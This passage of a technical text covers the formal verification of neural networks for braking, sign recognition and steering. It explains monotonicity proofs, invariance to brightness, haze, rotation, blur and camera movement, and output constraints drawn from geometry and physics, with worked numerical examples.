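Both copies must receive the same v. In Boetius and Leue's example, the front network orders only the input in question and lets the others differ between the copies, which is a much stronger requirement than monotonicity. The braking network would have to output at least as much braking at a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of zero as at 30 metres and 20 metres per second. Only a network whose output doesn't depend on any other input could satisfy that.

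A second difficulty is that D is exactly 0 when a equals b, so its minimum can never be positive. A verifier that requires a margin strictly above zero, as α,β-CROWN does, therefore cannot prove even a perfectly monotone network monotone. The engineer has to allow a tolerance, such as a rise of at most 0.01 m/s². Small rises cannot add up to more than this, because the query compares every pair of gaps, not just neighbouring ones.

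The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the maximum number of cases. Boetius and Leue did not test their encoding. They cite other researchers' proofs of global robustness and fairness as evidence that it is now feasible to verify properties of the whole input range, which verifiers in 2017 could not handle.

### The sign of the slope

Liu and colleagues need only one copy, because they bound the slope of the network instead of comparing two outputs. In a network with one layer of ReLUs, let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to unit i, and aᵢ the weight from that unit to the output. With zᵢ = 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not,

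slope in input j = Σᵢ aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · zᵢ

As in output range analysis, inequalities connect each zᵢ to the input x. If the unit's input wᵢ·x + bᵢ always lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, they are

lᵢ·(1 − zᵢ) ≤ wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢ·zᵢ

A mixed-integer solver finds the lowest slope of the output with respect to input j over all permitted inputs. If that slope is not negative, the output never falls as input j rises.

For the braking network, the slope in g is −10z₁ + 5z₂, and the solver looks for its highest value because the request should fall as g increases. It finds +5, at z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1. Adding the condition v ≥ g does not change this, because when v = g the first unit's input is zero and the inequalities allow z₁ to be 0 or 1. With v ≥ g + 0.01, the first unit must be active, so the slope is at most −5 and the proof succeeds.

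Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical for around 1,000 ReLUs, but the bound from a solver that stops early is enough if its sign proves monotonicity. They divide deeper networks into two-layer blocks and prove that each block is increasing. This check can miss monotone networks, since two decreasing blocks in succession also form an increasing network, so they train every block to be increasing. Verifying a two-layer network with 100 units in its first layer took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores.

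Monotonicity also makes output bounds easy to calculate. For gaps from 20 to 40 metres and closing speeds from 12 to 16 metres per second, v exceeds g throughout. The highest request therefore occurs at the shortest gap and highest speed, and the lowest at the longest gap and lowest speed. Running the network on these two inputs gives the exact range, 2.0 to 6.0 m/s², whereas interval arithmetic gave 2.0 to 7.0 m/s².

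### Networks that are monotone by construction

An engineer can instead choose a network architecture that is monotonic whatever weights it learns. If every weight is non-negative and every activation function is increasing, raising an input can never lower the output. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a more flexible method by Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023). The engineer specifies whether the output should rise with each input, fall with it, or be unrestricted. These choices determine the signs of the first layer's weights, and all later weights are non-negative.

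The gap has a weight of +1 in the braking network's second unit, which this recipe forbids. If training sets that weight to zero, the unit never becomes active and the request is 10 × max(0, v − g), which is monotone everywhere. But monotonicity constrains only the direction of the response. At a gap of 90 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the new network requests only 1.0 m/s², whereas the original requested 5.5 m/s² and stopping in time takes 2.2 m/s².

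A ReLU network with non-negative weights is also always convex, so its output can rise more and more steeply but can never level off. It could not learn a braking request that climbs with closing speed and flattens near the tyres' limit. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), combining curves that flatten with curves that do not removes this restriction.

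Liu and colleagues avoid it by leaving the weights unconstrained. They train an ordinary network with a penalty for slopes of the wrong sign at 1,024 random inputs per step, run the verifier, and increase the penalty tenfold if the proof fails. In four of their networks, 28 to 43 per cent of the paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of the weights would not have proved monotonicity. The table gives their test accuracy in per cent. A deep lattice network is made of learned lookup tables that interpolate between their entries.

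| Data | Proved after training | Non-negative weights | Deep lattice network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 68.8 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| Loan default | 65.2 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Chest X-ray with patient data | 66.3 | 64.7 | 65.4 |

The differences are small. Decision trees with a monotonicity constraint reached 68.5 per cent accuracy on the reoffending data, and the remaining 0.3-point difference amounts to about four of the 1,235 people in the test set. The comparison covers only monotone models, so it does not measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

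The effect of a monotonicity constraint on accuracy depends on whether the true relationship is monotone. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained networks on formulas that rise with every input. With four inputs, the median squared error was 0.01 for their monotone network and 105 for an unconstrained network of the same family, which had overfitted. On other data the constraint can reduce accuracy. *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes* (2024) reports that a stronger monotonicity penalty reduced the accuracy of a model that predicts remaining service life, especially for units that still had a long life ahead.

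Some functions should rise in one region and fall in another. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) builds a network as the difference of two monotone ones. The combined network need not be monotone, but its output can still be bounded with little computation. The upper bound is the first network's output at the highest corner of the input range minus the second network's output at the lowest corner. Since max(0, v − g) equals max(v, g) − g, the braking network can also take this form, and the method gives bounds of 2.0 to 7.0 m/s² for the range above, the same as interval arithmetic.

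The improvement comes from training, which penalises wide bounds. In Fingerhut and colleagues' experiments, training brought the width of the bounds to within 0.5 per cent of the smallest that any such difference can achieve. They report no loss of accuracy, which slightly overstates the result. For a three-layer model of a pendulum, the share of unexplained variance rose from 0.58 to 1.22 per cent, though results varied considerably between training runs.

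### Aircraft and road traffic

Stopping distance has an industrial counterpart in aviation. Airbus's approved reference models for braking distance need too much memory and computing time to run on board, so a small network has to stand in for them (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*). Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) analyse a network of this kind in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, and expect that future regulations may require formal proof of monotonicity. They use a mixed-integer solver to calculate lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails.

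Such a figure is more informative than a plain failure. An engineer can bound it for the braking network by dividing the input range into 100 equal boxes. The request rises with the gap throughout 20 of them and in parts of 10 more, so the share lies between 20 and 30 per cent. With 400 boxes it lies between 22.5 and 27.5 per cent, and the exact value is 25. This is a share of input combinations, though, and a car may spend much more or much less than a quarter of its driving time in that region.

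*IPC Project ForMuLA*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the agency's 2023 project with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace on formal methods for machine learning. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. According to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), they verified the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity.

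The guarantee for this kind of network is narrower than the one for the braking network. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replace each global property with local ones at the test data points. They leave to future work how much this misses. Ladner and colleagues describe monotonic shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from a given point in the verification competition's version of the case, still in use in 2026. EASA concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

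*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) uses a car-following model, without a neural network, in which the physics preserves an order. If two cars follow the same leader with the same engine torque, the one that starts faster and closer stays faster and closer. *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* (2026) discusses a network that learns how traffic slows as the road fills up. The network's structure can fix the speed at free flow on an empty road and at zero on a full one. Between these two points, the learned speed may still exceed free flow or become negative unless the structure also enforces monotonicity.

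### When the expected direction is wrong

Liu and colleagues expect monotonicity to improve predictions only if the assumed direction is true. In a car, a plausible direction can be wrong because of what the other inputs mean. Suppose a braking network reads the gap now and the gap half a second ago, but not the closing speed. If the gap is 30 metres now and was 35 metres before, the car is closing at 10 metres per second. If the earlier gap were 37 metres, the car would be closing at 14 metres per second and would need to brake harder. The requested braking should therefore decrease as the current gap grows but increase as the earlier gap grows. Requiring it to decrease with both would make the network dangerous.

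Other relationships are not monotone. A tyre's braking force rises with wheel slip up to a peak and then falls as the tyre begins to slide, so a monotone estimate of the force must be wrong on one side of the peak.

If an engineer specifies the wrong direction of monotonicity, a verifier can return a pair of inputs that violates the property, and the engineer can notice the mistake by comparing the pair with the physics. A network that is monotone by construction has no such pair. Training fits it to the data as closely as the constraint allows, so the mistake shows up only as errors on examples that contradict the constraint, if the data contain any.

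### Why the property rarely applies to pixels

For camera images, there is usually no fixed direction in which a pixel's brightness should change the output. A brighter pixel may be evidence for a pedestrian in a reflective jacket at night but against one in dark clothes in front of a snowbank. To study monotone networks on images with known causes, Krasnov and colleagues had to generate artificial 20-by-20-pixel images of ellipses in which every pixel depends monotonically on three hidden quantities.

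They also prove that a network that converts inputs into features can be made monotone in every input by at most doubling the number of features. Any smooth function is the sum of a rising and a falling part, so the network can output the rising part and the negated falling part as separate rising features. But a program that uses these features can subtract the second from the first to recover the original function, so monotonicity in the pixels places no useful constraint on the final decision.

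In the chest X-ray experiment, Liu and colleagues left the image unconstrained and required monotonicity only in the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they required the output to be monotonic in two learned units, so the proof does not cover how the image determines the values of those units.

Monotonicity can be used in the same way in the car software that processes the detector's output. An engineer can require that the braking request never falls when the detector's score for a pedestrian rises and distance and speed stay the same. The proof then involves a few measured or calculated numbers. Cofer considers aviation's highest levels of assurance attainable for such inputs, but not yet for images. The proof does not guarantee that the detector gives a real pedestrian a high score.

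## Invariance to physical transformations

A single pixel has no direction in which it should push the output, but a physical cause changes all the pixels together, and a formula can often describe how. Dusk darkens the whole image, and a loose bracket tilts it. An engineer can write such a change as a function T with a few parameters κ, such as an angle or a haze density. For a recorded image x̂ with label y, the property is

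for every κ in B: y has the highest score in f(T(x̂, κ))

where B is the permitted range of the parameters. This is classification robustness with a different perturbation set. The changes to each pixel can be very large, but the set has only as many dimensions as T has parameters. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, point out that a large enough set of independent pixel changes might also contain the transformed images. It would contain so many other images, however, that the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

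### Brightness and contrast as a layer

Let a be a change in contrast and b a change in brightness, so that each pixel becomes

x′ᵢ = a·x̂ᵢ + b

The photograph x̂ is fixed during the proof, and only a and b vary. The formula is therefore an ordinary network layer with two inputs and one output per pixel, whose weights are x̂ᵢ and 1. A unit in the network's own first layer, with weights wᵢ and constant c, then receives

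Σ wᵢ·x′ᵢ + c = a·(Σ wᵢ·x̂ᵢ) + b·(Σ wᵢ) + c

The two sums in brackets are constants that a program calculates once. The verifier analyzes a network with two inputs, however many pixels the camera has, and all later layers are unchanged.

Suppose a unit detects the edge of a traffic sign in a row of four pixels with the values 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. It computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − 0.6, and a positive result means "edge". On the original image the result is 0.6. With the layer in front, the result is 1.2a − 0.6, because the four weights sum to zero and b cancels. If a lies between 0.7 and 1 and b between −0.1 and 0.2, the lowest result is 0.24, so the unit detects the edge for every a and b in these ranges.

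A proof that treats the pixels separately fails on the same ranges. The two bright pixels range from 0.46 to 1.0 and the two dark ones from 0.04 to 0.4, so the lower bound is 2 × 0.46 − 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.48. That value occurs only when the bright pixels are at their darkest while the dark pixels are at their brightest, which no change in lighting produces.

A camera cannot record values below 0 or above 1, so the engineer also has to clip the result to that interval. Two ReLUs per pixel do this exactly, since max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) equals 0 when z is below 0, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is above 1. Each pixel that reaches a limit somewhere in the range adds one more ReLU that the verifier may have to split.

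*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) puts such layers in front of any image classifier so that existing verifiers for pixel noise can handle physically meaningful changes.

### Haze on speed signs

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe uniform haze of colour C and density ε as

x′ᵢ = (1 − ε)·x̂ᵢ + ε·C

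At haze density ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single colour, C. Haze can be encoded with the same layer as brightness and contrast, with a = 1 − ε and b = ε·C. In white haze the edge unit outputs 1.2 × (1 − ε) − 0.6, so it detects the edge at any density below 0.5. At a density of 0.5, the dark pixels have risen from 0.2 to 0.6. If each pixel can change independently, the proof for the same unit holds only for changes below 0.15 per pixel.

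Their contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε) with a cut-off at 0 and 1, is not linear in ε. Substituting s = 1 / (1 − ε) turns the fraction into s·(x − 0.5) + 0.5, which is linear in s, so the same layer handles it. Paterson and colleagues nevertheless used formal verification only for haze, and tested contrast and blur at sampled strengths.

They extended the verifier Marabou for the proofs and applied it to two small classifiers of German speed-limit signs, which had accuracies of 81.6 and 84.7 per cent on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. For 30 images of one sign class, they searched for the lowest haze density that changes the decision. In the six examples they print, this density ranges from 0.225 to 0.830. On the same images, independent pixel changes of 0.002 to 0.010 were enough to change the decision.

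The two measures also rank the networks differently. On one image, both networks failed at a pixel change of 0.002, but one withstood haze up to a density of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. On another, the network that was more sensitive to pixel noise withstood more haze. An engineer who chooses between networks by their robustness to pixel noise may therefore pick the one that fails at a lower haze density.

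For all 30 signs, testing had already found the same threshold as the proof, but on a classifier of everyday photographs the proof exposed an error that testing had missed. A binary search over densities reported that a picture of a truck was safe up to 0.365. Marabou found that the network already mistook the truck for a car at 0.0723. The network classified the picture correctly again at 0.18, so the search had skipped the densities that caused the error. Because only one parameter varied, testing on a fine grid would probably have caught the error, but with several parameters such a grid soon becomes too large.

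The range of haze densities needs an upper bound, because dense enough haze turns the image into a single flat colour that shows no sign. The two larger classifiers in the study both assigned this flat image to the same speed limit, so signs with that speed limit appeared almost immune to haze. The engineer has to end the range where a person could still read the sign, which is a judgement the verifier cannot check.

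### Rotation and the path of a pixel

Rotation moves the content of the image, so a pixel's new value depends on its neighbours. To fill one pixel of the rotated image, software turns its position back by the same angle and looks up that point in the original. The point usually lies between pixels, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels with larger weights for closer ones. As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc from one group of four pixels to the next, and the averaging formula changes each time. In an example by Durand and colleagues, one pixel of a traffic-sign image goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by 10 degrees.

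A one-dimensional shift shows the difficulty. A row of dark pixels with value 0.2 contains one bright pixel with value 0.8, and the row shifts to the right by t pixels, with t from 0 to 2. At the position just right of where the bright pixel started, the value rises from 0.2 to 0.8 at t = 1 and falls back to 0.2 at t = 2. A verifier can bound this peak exactly from above with the smaller of the two lines 0.2 + 0.6t and 1.4 − 0.6t. From below, it can use the larger of several lines, but such a curve can only bend upwards, so the best lower bound is the constant 0.2. Splitting the range at t = 1 makes both bounds exact, because each half of the curve is a straight line.

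Earlier methods enclosed every pixel's values in a fixed interval or between two straight lines. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, calculated such lines for any sequence of transformations, such as a rotation followed by a change of scale. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replaced each line with several connected pieces. Durand and colleagues use the same procedure, which for a lower bound has four steps:

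1. Split the range of angles, calculate the pixel's exact value at a number of sample angles, and fit a line just below these values in each part.
2. Work out the fastest rate L at which the gap between line and curve can change. Between two samples the curve may dip below the line.
3. For two neighbouring samples a distance h apart, where the line exceeds the curve by J₀ and J₁, the excess in between is at most (J₀ + J₁)/2 + L·h/2. Split the interval further until this limit is close to the largest excess found.
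4. Lower the line by that limit. It now lies below the whole curve.

If the samples are 0.1 degrees apart and L is 0.6 per degree, a line that touches the curve at both samples has to drop by at most 0.03. The program repeats this for every pixel and passes the bounds to a verifier. The bounds let each pixel vary independently between its two limits, so the proof covers somewhat more than the real rotated images.

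The calculation is slow because every pixel needs its own curve. For a rotation of up to 5 degrees, Durand and colleagues' re-implementation of the program by Batten and colleagues took 88 seconds per image of a handwritten digit and 910 seconds per small colour photograph. Their own program took 7 and 99 seconds on a laptop. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), from the Airbus and ONERA group that also studied runway detectors, runs the calculation on a graphics processor and reports better precision and speed than earlier tools. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) report a verifier between 60 and 42,600 times faster than its predecessors. It is fast enough to run during training, so the network learns to pass the proof, and they also applied it to a driving network.

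*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) treats the network's score as a function of angle, scale and shift, and searches that small space directly instead of using the pixel bounds. This works even for large classifiers of everyday photographs. The result is a proof only if it is known how fast the score can change as these parameters vary. If the program estimates that rate from samples, the result is a thorough test.

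### Blur

Out-of-focus lenses, grease and water droplets all cause blur. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, with the weights given by a small table called the kernel. In Paterson and colleagues' formula, the weights follow a bell curve whose width is the parameter, and they depend nonlinearly on that width.

For a fixed photograph, though, the blurred image is linear in the kernel's weights themselves, so an engineer can vary the kernel along a straight line from "no blur" to "full blur". For a row of pixels and an average over three of them, the weights are t/3, 1 − 2t/3 and t/3, with t from 0 to 1. The bright pixel of 0.8 between two dark ones of 0.2 then has the value 0.8 − 0.4t, which a layer with a single input can represent. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) use parameterised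 kernels to verify networks against blur from camera shake, splitting the parameter range for extra precision. On standard benchmarks, they proved robustness where the method they compared against could prove none.

Linear interpolation between two kernels produces some images that no lens produces. At t = 0.5, each pixel is the average of its sharp and blurred values, whereas a lens slightly out of focus spreads every point over a smaller disc. If only the size of the kernel matters, no verifier is needed. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) observes that kernel sizes are whole numbers no larger than the image, so a 48 by 48 pixel traffic sign has only 47 versions under an averaging filter. Running the network on all of them is a complete proof for that filter.

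### A camera that moves

Rotating the image about its centre is the simplest case of a camera that has moved. If the camera turns to the side, parts of the image move by different amounts. For a focal length of 500 pixels and a turn of 1 degree, the centre pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels away, and the pixel 200 to its right takes its value from a point 10.2 pixels away. If the camera changes position, near objects also move more than distant ones, and their distances can't be determined from the image alone.

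Durand and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the object is flat, which suits traffic signs and road markings. A homography relates two views of a flat surface. It is a formula that divides one linear expression in the pixel's coordinates by another, with coefficients determined by the camera's movement. The division makes the pixel curves more complicated than under plain rotation, but the four steps above still work as long as the denominator stays away from zero, which it does for small turns. If the camera turns without changing position, the formula is also exact for scenes that are not flat.

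They tested networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images from each data set, using VENUS, a verifier that is complete for this kind of bound. The table gives the percentage of images with a correct and provably unchanged decision.

| Camera movement | Range | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
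| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Along the x axis | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Along the y axis | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Along the z axis | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Verification took 8 seconds on average for the digits, 41 for the photographs and 5,324 for the traffic signs, where 178 cases ran out of time. The competition's traffic-sign networks already fail under tiny pixel noise, so the zeros in the last column don't show that verification against camera movement is impossible for traffic signs. The ranges are also hard to interpret because the data sets contain no information about the camera, and the researchers had to assume a focal length that gave plausible images. For the digits, the share proved under yaw was 76 per cent at 1 degree, 41 per cent at 4 degrees and zero at 10.

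A more realistic test used a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. Durand and colleagues could prove it stable for 16 per cent of the test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1 per cent when the camera turned by up to 1 degree. The classifier had not been trained for robustness, so these figures mainly show what an ordinary network achieves.

The verification competition also has a camera benchmark, MetaRoom, which uses indoor scenes. Ladner and colleagues give a hundred-thousandth of a metre and 0.00025 degrees as examples of its ranges of camera movement. At a distance of 20 metres, that angle moves the line of sight by less than a tenth of a millimetre. The benchmark also gives the verifier a separate range for each pixel, which loses the information that one movement caused all the changes. Success on it is therefore poor evidence of how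 a network would perform when its camera shakes on a rough road.

For larger movements, a statistical guarantee is easier to obtain than a proof. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) studies a robot that acts on images from a camera, which is randomly shifted by up to 1 millimetre and turned by up to 1 degree about each axis. A guarantee calibrated on such samples holds with a given probability for further movements drawn in the same way, but it does not rule out failure at a particular angle.

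Rotating a lidar scan requires no interpolation, because the scan is a list of points with coordinates. If the sensor turns by an angle θ, a point at (x, y) moves to (x·cos θ − y·sin θ, x·sin θ + y·cos θ), which is almost linear in θ for small angles. A turn of 1 degree moves a point 20 metres ahead sideways by 0.35 metres. The formula does not account for the turned beams hitting different spots. Many lidar networks also sort the points into a grid first. When a point crosses a cell border, the network's input jumps, and the verifier has to treat each possible crossing as a separate case.

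### When the output should move too

When an image shifts, a traffic sign in it keeps its class, but the box around it has to shift too, so requiring a fixed output would be wrong. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and the image moves right by s pixels. A perfect detector moves its box by s, and the IoU (the overlap measure for boxes) of the new box with the old one is (40 − s) / (40 + s). For s = 14 this is 0.48, so the perfect detector fails a test that requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while a faulty detector that leaves its box in place passes with an IoU of 1.

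The correct property is equivariance, which compares the new box with the old reference box moved by s. The verifier already has s as an input, so the engineer can add a connection that bypasses the network and subtracts s from the left and right edges of the predicted box. The property then has the same form as for pixel noise. Rotation takes more work because the size of the upright box is a nonlinear function of the angle. For example, a rectangle of 40 by 100 pixels that tilts by 5 degrees needs an upright box of about 49 by 103 pixels. The reference box therefore needs its own linear bounds.

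The same change in an image can have two causes that require different steering angles. If the camera turns by 1 degree in its bracket, the car still points along the lane and the correct steering angle stays the same, but if the whole car turns by 1 degree, the correct angle changes. The two images are nearly identical apart from visible parts of the car such as the bonnet, so a network that reads single images cannot satisfy both requirements exactly. The engineer has to write the property for a turn of the whole car and accept that a turned camera causes a steering error. A proof can then put an upper bound on that error over the bracket's tolerance.

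Changes in brightness and blur are simpler, since they leave the correct steering angle alone. The following study relies on this.

### An image generator in front of the network

So far every proof has started from one recorded photograph. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, join the network to an image generator, so that a single proof covers a continuous family of scenes. They drove a simulated car around a track and recorded camera images of 80 by 64 grey pixels with the steering commands. They then trained an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image to eight numbers, and the decoder D rebuilds the image from them. The verifier receives the decoder followed by the steering network F,

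H(z) = F(D(z))

and its inputs are the eight numbers z instead of 5,120 pixels.

To state a property such as "steer left in a left bend", they collected the images with a leftward steering command, encoded them and sampled from the region that these codes occupy, leaving out anything more than two standard deviations from the centre. The precondition is the convex hull of the samples, slightly enlarged, and the postcondition is that H(z) has the correct sign. Two properties of this kind concern left and right, and three others require the command to stay within a band, for example between 0.1 and 0.4. For robustness, they trained further autoencoders on images with altered brightness or vertical motion blur. They used α,β-CROWN as the verifier, and the table shows how many of the five properties it proved for two steering networks.

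| Images used to train the generator | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 5 |
| Brightness 80 to 120% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 60 to 140% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 50 to 150% | not reported | 3 |
| Blur over 1 to 2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Blur over 3 to 4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Blur over 5 to 6 pixels | not reported | 5 |

Each successful proof through the generator took less than two seconds. Proofs of the two left-and-right properties took less than one second through the generator, compared with 3 to 5 seconds directly on the pixels.

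The percentages in the table describe the generator's training images, whereas the proof covers all images the decoder produces from the chosen region. A darkened photograph of a particular bend is included only if its eight numbers lie in that region and the decoder rebuilds it faithfully. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the steering commands for a rebuilt image and its original differ by at most a small amount, and aim for about 1 per cent. If someone had established such a limit for every relevant image, the engineer could tighten the postcondition to allow for it. With a limit of 0.004, a proof that H(z) lies between 0.104 and 0.396 would guarantee a command between 0.1 and 0.4 for the real image. An average difference measured on recorded images doesn't provide such a limit.

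If the generator produces images that no camera would record, the verifier may return irrelevant counterexamples, and the engineer spends time on them or trains the network for scenes that do not exist. It is worse if the generator cannot produce something that occurs on the road, because the proof then does not cover it and the verdict does not reveal the gap. This study reduced its images to little more than the lane markings, which helps the autoencoder but removes everything else that might confuse a steering network. The cut-off at two standard deviations also excludes the rarest scenes.

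In one passage, the study labels images by the steering network's own commands. If the network steered left in some right bends, those images would be in its "left" set, and the proof would confirm the mistake. Elsewhere, the study describes its labels as the simulator's recorded commands, which avoids this problem. The generator must remain independent of the network under test, as with conditions learned on inner layers.

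### Real fog and the formula

Critics of parameterised proofs object that fog and dirt on a real road do not follow the formula. The objection is reasonable for haze, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze requires complex models. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Over a distance d, it removes a share 1 − e^(−βd) of the light from an object, where β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, the haze density is 0.45 for a pedestrian 20 metres away and 0.95 for a building 100 metres away. Uniform haze therefore describes a flat sign fairly well, since all its points are about equally far away, but it describes a street poorly. For a street, the engineer needs the distance of every pixel and a formula with β as its parameter, which requires linear bounds, as rotation does.

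The physical formula also converts the abstract density into a visibility. If a sign stands 20 metres away, the densities of 0.225 and 0.830 at which the speed-sign classifiers failed correspond to visibilities of roughly 235 and 34 metres. A carmaker can compare these distances with the minimum visibility at which it allows the function to operate.

Cameras cause another discrepancy. Haze mixes light, but most cameras store pixel values after a correction curve that brightens dark areas, commonly close to x^(1/2.2), so applying the haze formula to the stored values gives wrong results. In white haze with a density of 0.25, the dark pixels of the sign's edge have a value of 0.55 instead of the predicted 0.40, and the edge unit already reaches its threshold. According to the formula, this would not happen until a density of 0.5. The proof is correct only for a camera without a correction curve.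 The engineer can repair it by applying the haze to the light and then the curve to the result, with linear bounds for the curve.

To find such errors, the engineer photographs the same scene in clear air and in fog, finds the density that fits best and measures how far each pixel still deviates from the formula. The property can then allow an independent error of that size in every pixel on top of the haze. For the edge unit, an error of 0.05 per pixel lowers the provable density from 0.5 to 0.33. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* proposes proofs of this kind for blur, which affects neighbouring pixels together, combined with separate noise in each pixel. The measured error holds only for the recorded scenes, so the engineer still has to argue that other fog deviates no more from the formula.

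The formula can also come from the hardware's manufacturer. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study of a network that detects wildfires, uses the sensor manufacturer's blur formula, which has four parameters: two for the target's position, one for the spread of the blur and one for the target's intensity. Since the verifier could not handle this formula, the researchers trained a small network to approximate it and joined this network to the detector. They consider the approximation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. A carmaker could ask its camera supplier for such a formula, and would do well to add the approximation error to the permitted noise instead of neglecting it.

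Wider parameter ranges help only when the real effect is a stronger version of the modelled one. Increasing the density of a uniform haze cannot reproduce the effect of a raindrop, which distorts one part of the image and leaves the rest sharp. Paterson and colleagues leave raindrops to future work. Separate proofs for several effects also do not cover their combination. A network proved stable under haze and, separately, under camera tilt may still fail when both occur, so the engineer has to put both parameters into one query.

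## Consistency with geometry and physics

A detector's output can stay stable under haze and camera tilt and still describe something impossible, such as a pedestrian four metres tall. Geometry, mechanics and the meanings of words rule out many combinations of outputs. Engineers can write these constraints as properties that relate the network's outputs to one another or to measured inputs.

### Heights, paths and labels

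An upright person who is H metres tall and stands d metres from the camera appears about f·H/d pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels, an adult of 1.7 metres at a distance of 20 metres fills 42.5 pixels. Suppose a detector outputs the height h of a box and the distance d of the person in it. An engineer who accepts people between 0.5 and 2.4 metres tall can then require

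250 ≤ h·d ≤ 1,200

A box 100 pixels high at a reported distance of 20 metres gives a product of 2,000, which would mean a person 4 metres tall, so the box height, the distance or the label must be wrong. The lower limit is less reliable because a parked van can hide someone's legs and shorten the box.

A predicted path for a car has to respect the car's steering and its tyres. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) limits the curvature of a path, which is one divided by the turning radius, to tan(δ)/L, where δ is the largest steering angle and L the wheelbase. For 40 degrees and 2.8 metres, the tightest radius is 3.3 metres. Tyre grip sets a limit that depends on speed. A car at speed s on a path of curvature κ accelerates sideways at s²·κ, and dry tyres deliver about 10 m/s², so at 20 metres per second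 the tightest possible radius is 40 metres. Braking uses the same grip, so for a car that brakes at a while it turns, the condition is roughly

a² + (s²·κ)² ≤ 10²

Rules about labels are simpler, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) gives 243 such rules for the 41 labels in a set of 22 street videos. It includes only rules that every label in the recordings satisfies. This excludes "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which people break, but also the rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the car, which some incorrect labels violate.

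They then ran six video networks on the data. More than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule, and every network at some point labelled a traffic light both red and green. The 90 per cent figure may exaggerate the problem, because a prediction without any labels breaks exactly two rules. One requires every box to be labelled as a road user or a traffic light, and the other requires every box not labelled as a traffic light to have a location. Most predictions broke about two rules, so many of the violations may be missing labels rather than contradictions.

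Ordinary verifiers can check the traffic-light rule that red and green are never both present. If a label counts as present when its score exceeds θ, the rule requires the smaller of the red and green scores to be at most θ. The smaller of two numbers p and q is p − max(0, p − q), which takes one extra ReLU to compute. Rules from mechanics are harder to check, as in the case of the braking network.

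### The stopping requirement

If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed and the brakes act without delay, the required deceleration for a closing speed s and a gap d is s²/(2d), or 2v²/g in the network's units. At 30 metres and 14 metres per second, the network outputs 4.0 m/s², more than the required 3.3, so the property holds. At 20 metres and 16 metres per second, it outputs 6.0 m/s², less than the required 6.4. A car that braked at a constant 6.0 m/s² would hit the vehicle ahead at a closing speed of 4 metres per second.

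While only the first unit is active, the request is sufficient exactly when the gap divided by the closing speed lies between 1.38 and 3.62 seconds. Above 3.62 seconds a shortfall does no immediate harm, because the car can brake harder later, but below 1.38 seconds a shortfall is dangerous. The precondition should therefore select urgent situations but exclude those where braking cannot prevent a collision. For example, with a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 16 metres per second, the car would need to decelerate at 12.8 m/s², which is more than the tyres can deliver.

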